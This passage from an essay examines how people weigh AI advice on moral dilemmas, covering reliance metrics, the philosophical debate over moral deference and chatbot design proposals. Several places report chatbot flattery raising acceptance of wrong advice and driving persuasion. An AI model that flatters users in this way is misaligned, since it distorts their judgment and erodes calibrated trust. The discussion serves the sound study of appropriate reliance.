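The benchmark weight of 0.50 assumes that the judge and the adviser are equally accurate. Suppose instead that their estimates of the coins in a jar have standard deviations of 20 coins for the judge and 10 for the adviser, with errors that are still unbiased and independent. At a weight of w, the error variance of the final estimate is then (1 − w)² × 400 + w² × 100, and the best weight is the one that makes this smallest:

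best weight = judge's error variance ÷ (judge's error variance + adviser's error variance) = 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8

The final estimate then has a standard deviation of 8.9 coins, slightly better than the adviser's 10. A judge who gave the advice a weight of 0.39, the average in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, would end up with 12.8. The formula depends heavily on the two errors being independent. If they correlated at 0.5, perhaps because both people overlooked the same hidden coins, the best weight would be 1, since the judge's estimate would add nothing to the adviser's.

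Many studies of AI advice use questions with two options, where there is no distance to weigh. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such experiments on "appropriate reliance", which means following the AI when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. Older measures look only at the final answer, so they give people credit for agreeing with a correct AI even if they had the same answer from the start. Ten of the 22 studies avoid this by counting only disagreements in which one side was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the two measures, which amount to this:

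relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Judging whether reliance is calibrated requires knowing both how often people follow the AI when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. For example, two people might each disagree with an AI on 100 two-choice questions, of which the AI gets 60 right, and each follow its advice 60 times. If the first person follows 54 correct recommendations and 6 wrong ones, they get 88 questions right, while the second, who follows 36 correct recommendations and 24 wrong ones, gets 52.

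*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the loss caused by relying on advice too much or too little overall and the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. The second person's main problem is telling good advice from bad. They would have scored 60 by following the AI every time, so their main problem is not over-reliance, even though they accepted 24 wrong recommendations.

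Changes to the advice can make people rely on it more without making their reliance better calibrated. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel, 2026), 462 working adults compared populations in six trials, and an AI always recommended the option the participant had not chosen. A version of the AI that acknowledged the participant's thinking and called the first answer understandable raised the odds of accepting correct advice by 80% and the odds of accepting wrong advice by 51%. The difference between those increases could be due to chance.

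Explanations had a similar effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but showed no sign of helping people tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the share of appropriate decisions.

### What a moral case lacks

According to Guo and colleagues, a benchmark for reliance needs five things. The laptop case supplies two of them.

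| What the benchmark needs | Coins in a jar | Laptop case |
|---|---|---|
| A true answer | The number of coins | No agreed way to find one |
| A model of how often each side is right | Past errors | No record of errors |
| The information available | The jar and the advice | The dilemma and the advice |
| The possible actions | Any number | Keep the promise or sell for more |
| A scoring rule | The size of the error | How bad each mistake would be, which is itself a moral question |

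How far a substitute can fill these gaps depends on what someone thinks a moral answer is. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, so they can accept indirect evidence of an adviser's accuracy even though researchers can't observe it directly. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, points out that someone could check an adviser on questions they can judge well themselves, then rely on it for other moral questions.

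*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes a way to judge advisers without feedback, by how often they agree with one's most confident answers. Suppose someone is right on 95% of the two-option questions they feel sure about and 60% of the rest. If errors are independent, an adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 86% of the sure questions, and one who is right 70% of the time will agree on 68%. On the other questions, the two advisers will agree with them 58% and 54% of the time, which hardly distinguishes the advisers.

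For moral questions, the method assumes that people's confident opinions are usually correct and that the adviser doesn't share their mistakes. Both assumptions are doubtful for a chatbot trained on human writing, because it may have learned the same prejudices people have.

Relativists hold that the right answer depends on the standards of a person or a society. For them, whether a judgment fits those standards nearly settles whether it is right, though they still have to decide whose standards count and whether a person's first reactions matter as much as their settled views. Realists can't rely on fit to that extent, because someone with cruel values may follow advice that fits those values perfectly and still do wrong.

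People who are uncertain between moral theories can express their doubt as a probability and update it. Suppose the seller thinks there is a 40% chance that taking the $300 is right, and a chatbot recommends taking it. The seller's estimate should rise to 73% if the chatbot is right about such questions 80% of the time, but only to 45% if it is right 55% of the time. This simple calculation requires knowing the chatbot's reliability, which is one of the missing inputs.

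### Tests that need no answer key

Researchers can still test whether people respond to the right features of advice, and each test detects one way of relying on advice badly.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons move the person more than bad ones | Accepting a recommendation whatever its basis | Reasons the person had already thought of |
| The person reaches the same verdict when the case is reworded | Passing on an adviser's inconsistency | A bias that appears in every wording |
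| Irrelevant cues make no difference | The pull of flattery or fluent prose | Cues that the researcher wrongly thinks relevant |
| The final judgment fits the person's considered values | Advice that draws people away from what they care about | Values that ought to change |
| The person can explain the final judgment | Conclusions that rest only on the adviser's word | Explanations made up afterwards |
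| The person handles the factual parts correctly | Reliance on false claims | Any moral disagreement left once the facts are settled |

The first test is harder to pass than it sounds, because in earlier experiments adding good reasons to a recommendation did not detectably increase its influence. The second is important because chatbots' verdicts can depend on wording. For the third, flattery is an obvious cue to vary, because it was the strategy most strongly associated with successful persuasion in the conversations about factual questions that Jones and colleagues analysed.

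A researcher can measure someone's values with a standard questionnaire, preferably a few days before they get the advice. But a value doesn't always determine what someone should do. Someone who cares about their friends might go to a friend's birthday party to show it, or stay home because they think wearing themselves out would hurt the friendship. So the researcher should also ask for the person's considered judgments on a few cases similar to the one the advice is about.

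One of the explanation test's two weaknesses is rationalisation. In their 2025 experiment, Krügel and colleagues asked participants who had followed the advice to rate its plausibility from 0 to 6. The same advice, supported by an argument, scored 4.31 when participants thought it came from ChatGPT and 3.79 when they thought it came from a moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow the advice first and justify it later. Experimenters can make rationalisation harder by asking people to apply their explanation to a new case.

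The other weakness is that some people make good judgments but have trouble explaining them. A person may reliably notice when an email is rude without being able to say why, and the same may be true of unfairness.

### One participant's results

An invented participant, Ruth, judges a long series of dilemmas like the laptop case on the slider from −50 to +50. Her first answers average +30, on the side of keeping promises. The chatbot always recommends the selfish option, which we place at −50. The shifts in her answers described below exclude changes she would have made without advice.

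| Test | Ruth's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Moves 16 points for good reasons, 6 for irrelevant ones | Passes |
| Rewording | Final answers to two wordings differ by 5 points; answers to an identical case differ by 6 | Passes |
| Irrelevant cues | Moves 18 points when the chatbot compliments her, 9 when it doesn't | Fails |
| Own values | Sides with the value she ranked higher in 17 of 20 cases before advice and 16 after | Passes |
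| Explanation | Gives a relevant reason in 8 of 10 cases but applies it to a new case in only 4 | Mixed |
| Facts | A false claim adds 12 points of movement; correcting it removes 4 | Fails |

When the advice comes with good reasons, Ruth gives it a weight of 16 ÷ 80, or 0.20. But a compliment doubles how far she moves, and 8 points of her movement rest on a claim that she now knows to be false. A researcher who looked only at the weight of 0.20 would miss both problems and might call her cautious, perhaps too cautious. Telling her to trust chatbots less would not address either problem, and could make her ignore the good reasons too.

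Averaging the six results into one score would hide this and suggest more precision than anyone could achieve with one person. If Ruth's movements have a standard deviation of 20 points across cases, she would need to judge 32 cases with good reasons and another 32 with irrelevant ones for a 10-point difference to be twice its standard error. The tests are therefore more practical for groups, although a group can pass on average while some of its members fail badly.

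The six tests are better at detecting bad reliance than at confirming good reliance. A person with consistent but terrible values might pass all six, so passing them would not prove that the person's reliance was right, especially to a moral realist.

### The dispute over moral deference

Philosophers disagree about how much Ruth's difficulty with new cases matters. In an example from Alison Hills, Eleanor enjoys meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that adults have strong reasons not to settle moral questions this way.

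Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she lacks moral understanding. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* summarises Hills's view of such understanding as the ability to explain why something is right or wrong, follow other people's explanations and reach moral conclusions oneself. Eleanor wouldn't know what to conclude about eggs, for example. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* describes a related objection, that an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Someone who keeps a promise because a chatbot said so has done the right thing for a different reason.

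Howell's objection is about character. He imagines an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question, and supposes that its answers are true. Relying on it still seems worse than relying on a map, and he thinks the difficulty of identifying moral experts can't fully explain why. He supports this with a case where you rely only on your former self. If you had amnesia and discovered what you used to think your wife's name was, you should believe it. If you discovered that you used to think abortion was wrong, adopting that belief on the same basis would seem strange, even though you have no reason to suspect your former self of lying.

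Howell argues that needing to defer shows that something is missing in a person, and that deferring can make that deficiency worse. A kind person has correct beliefs about kindness and the feelings and habits that go with them. Accepting someone else's verdict doesn't supply those feelings and habits. Roger Crisp also objects that deference is unvirtuous. Others, including Shannon Vallor, worry that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them.

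*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) defends relying on moral advice with an everyday example. A couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. Nothing seems wrong with taking the friend's answer. Sliwa gives two reasons for listening to the friend. The couple stand to gain from one answer, so their own judgment may be biased. Some people are also better at telling fair from unfair, just as some doctors are better at reading X-rays.

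The interests of people who might suffer from a mistake also matter. In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so deferring to a moral expert can be required as well as permissible. Proposals for artificial moral advisers build on similar thinking. Savulescu and Maslen suggested in 2015 that an AI could help correct its users' biases, and Giubilini and Savulescu later proposed one that would apply the user's own moral standards more consistently than the user can.

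To the objection that moral advice doesn't provide understanding, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, replies that ignoring a reliable adviser doesn't provide it either. Eleanor can accept today that eating meat is wrong and work out why tomorrow. Sliwa adds that taking advice can train a person's judgment, as it trains a junior doctor's. She also thinks the most disturbing examples have another explanation, such as that a man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is troubling because he needs to ask.

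Howell's reply is to concede most of the practical point. He accepts that people should often defer when the alternative is a serious risk of doing wrong, and claims only that it would have been better to reach the same knowledge without deferring. He also distinguishes three kinds of deference, which he finds increasingly troubling:

- **Empirical.** The seller relies on the adviser for a fact, such as whether the uncle will mind.
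- **Derivative.** The seller cares about both promises and money, and relies on the adviser to work out which matters more here.
- **Foundational.** The seller relies on the adviser to say whether promises matter at all.

An adviser of the kind Giubilini and Savulescu propose would mostly invite derivative deference, so it avoids the objection in its strongest form.

The two sides now disagree more about what the seller loses by deferring than about what the seller should do. Much of this depends on facts that nobody has established. Suppose someone gets 70% of their moral decisions right alone and an adviser would get 85% right. Deferring on 100 decisions prevents 15 wrong ones. But if the habit lowers the person's own accuracy to 60%, and they make another 200 decisions without the adviser, it causes 20 wrong decisions. The case for deference depends on the adviser being more reliable than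 the person, and the evidence doesn't show that chatbots are more reliable on contested questions. Sliwa's point about bias is easier to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot wouldn't benefit from the extra $100.

### Which adviser people choose

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a study from November 2026, examined whether people want an adviser that agrees with them. Its 121 participants in the US and UK filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three chatbots replied to each. Suppose a participant valued caring for others more than achievement:

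| Adviser | Reply about the party | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Same option, same value | Go, because being there shows you care | 31% |
| Same option, other value | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Opposite option, same value | Stay home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision, participants most often chose the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite option. The researchers suggest that people may value a different recommendation when it is based on what they care about. This would help calibration, since people who looked only for agreement would learn little from advice.

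But a simpler explanation is that participants chose the adviser that recommended the option they preferred and ignored its reasons. Two of the three advisers recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, and together they received 60% of the choices. The researchers inferred that option from the questionnaire and didn't ask participants what they would do, so some may have preferred the other one. If those participants made 40% of the choices, the first two advisers would get 30% each and the third would get 40%, which is almost exactly what happened. Adding a fourth adviser that recommended the other option based on the other value would separate the explanations. If shared reasons matter, participants should choose it less often than the adviser that reached the same conclusion from their own values.

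Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, and could now refuse them all. They did so in 12% of choices about consulting an adviser, 27% about letting one draft a message and 38% about letting one act on their behalf. The comparison between consulting and acting is the strongest, because both used the same six tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates. Participants no longer preferred the adviser with the opposite recommendation, though they could no longer see what the advisers would say.

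People with stronger values refused more often. The third of participants with the strongest values refused in 41% of drafting choices, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. People therefore seem to become more careful as they give up control, which is reasonable whether or not moral questions have right answers. But the tasks were hypothetical and the researchers didn't measure changes in judgment, so participants who refused to let a chatbot act might still have followed its advice closely.

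### Designs that might improve reliance

The simplest proposal is for chatbots to decline to give moral advice. Krügel and colleagues note that developers can train them to do this, and that by 2023 ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side. They also doubt that a chatbot will always notice a moral problem. For example, someone might ask how to word an advertisement for a laptop and mention only in passing that an uncle has already agreed to buy it. Refusing to advise also leaves people alone with their biases, including people who would have benefited from a second view.

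A chatbot could instead present the arguments on both sides. The nearest evidence comes from factual tasks, where Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the few methods that improved appropriate reliance. They found no such effect for several common kinds of explanation or for showing the AI's uncertainty. Two-sided advice is particularly risky on moral questions because giving both options equal space can make a clear case look evenly balanced. For example, someone who asks whether to falsely tell the uncle that thieves took the laptop doesn't need arguments for lying.

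Some philosophers, such as Lara and Deckers, think the chatbot should first ask questions, as Socrates did. It might ask the seller what the uncle is expecting, or how the seller would feel in the uncle's place. Answering them would exercise the abilities that Hills values and supply facts that the advice depends on. But questions can steer people as effectively as recommendations, and users who want a quick verdict may not answer them. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such questions make reliance on moral advice better calibrated.

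**Recording a view before seeing the advice.** This is the best studied of the four proposals, although the studies again used factual questions. It is a form of "cognitive forcing", making people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis report that cognitive forcing improved appropriate reliance, but *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cautions that it can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance.

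Research on human advice gives reasons both for and against forming your own estimate before hearing other people's. Minson and Mueller asked pairs of people to agree on estimates without first committing to their own. Their average error was 40.4 percentage points, compared with 34.4 for the average of two independent estimates, so talking first apparently lost the pairs some of the benefit of combining two people's judgments. But Yaniv (2012) found that when people estimated the calories in food, those who could first form their own estimate clung to it and were less accurate than those who had only others' opinions to go on.

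The two results are compatible. An independent estimate contains useful information, but the person who made it tends to give it too much weight. A chatbot might therefore record the user's view, show it again beside the advice, and ask what has changed. For moral decisions, this has a benefit besides accuracy because it lets users see whether the chatbot changed their minds. Participants in Krügel and colleagues' 2023 experiment were poor at judging this for themselves.

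Measuring how far people move isn't enough to compare these designs, because a design can reduce reliance without making it more discriminating. This would happen if a design halved Ruth's movement for good reasons from 16 points to 8, and for irrelevant reasons from 6 to 3. A better design would reduce only her movement for irrelevant reasons. Researchers could randomly assign people to ordinary advice or one of the four designs, then compare the groups on the difference between the two kinds of movement and on the other tests.

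### When millions receive the same advice

Even when each person's reliance on advice is well calibrated, sharing an adviser can make the crowd's average less accurate. In the jar of coins example, suppose a million people estimate independently, each with a standard deviation of 20. Their errors cancel out, so the crowd's average is almost exactly right. If everyone then consults the same adviser, whose standard deviation is 10, and gives its estimate the best weight of 0.8, each person's standard deviation falls from 20 to 8.9. But the adviser's error is now in every answer, so the crowd's average has a standard deviation of 8.

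Moral opinions don't average out to a known truth in this way, but people often discover their moral mistakes because someone disagrees with them. If every friend the seller might ask has consulted the same chatbot, their agreement is weak evidence that the chatbot was right. Suppose that friends and a chatbot each give bad advice on 10% of moral questions. If people ask different friends, about 10% of them go wrong on any given question, and the rest can object. If they all ask the chatbot, everyone goes wrong on the same 10% of questions and nobody goes wrong on the others.

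This also gives developers great influence, as Krügel and colleagues point out. A change in training that moves each user's judgment by a few points would be hard for any user to notice, yet it could shift opinion across a whole country. One advantage of this dependence is that a developer who finds an error can correct it for everyone at once.

Using several chatbots would help only as far as they differ, and the ones that researchers have compared agree on most verdicts. An adviser that worked from each user's values would produce more variety, but it might also leave people's prejudices unchallenged. Studies of individuals can't detect the problem, because every participant could pass the six tests while disagreement disappeared from the population. Researchers could instead study groups. Members of some groups would all get the same chatbot's advice, containing a moral error of a kind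 almost everyone would recognise. Members of other groups would get advice from different sources, only one of which contained the error. The groups would then discuss the case, and the researchers could compare how often each type of group found the mistake.
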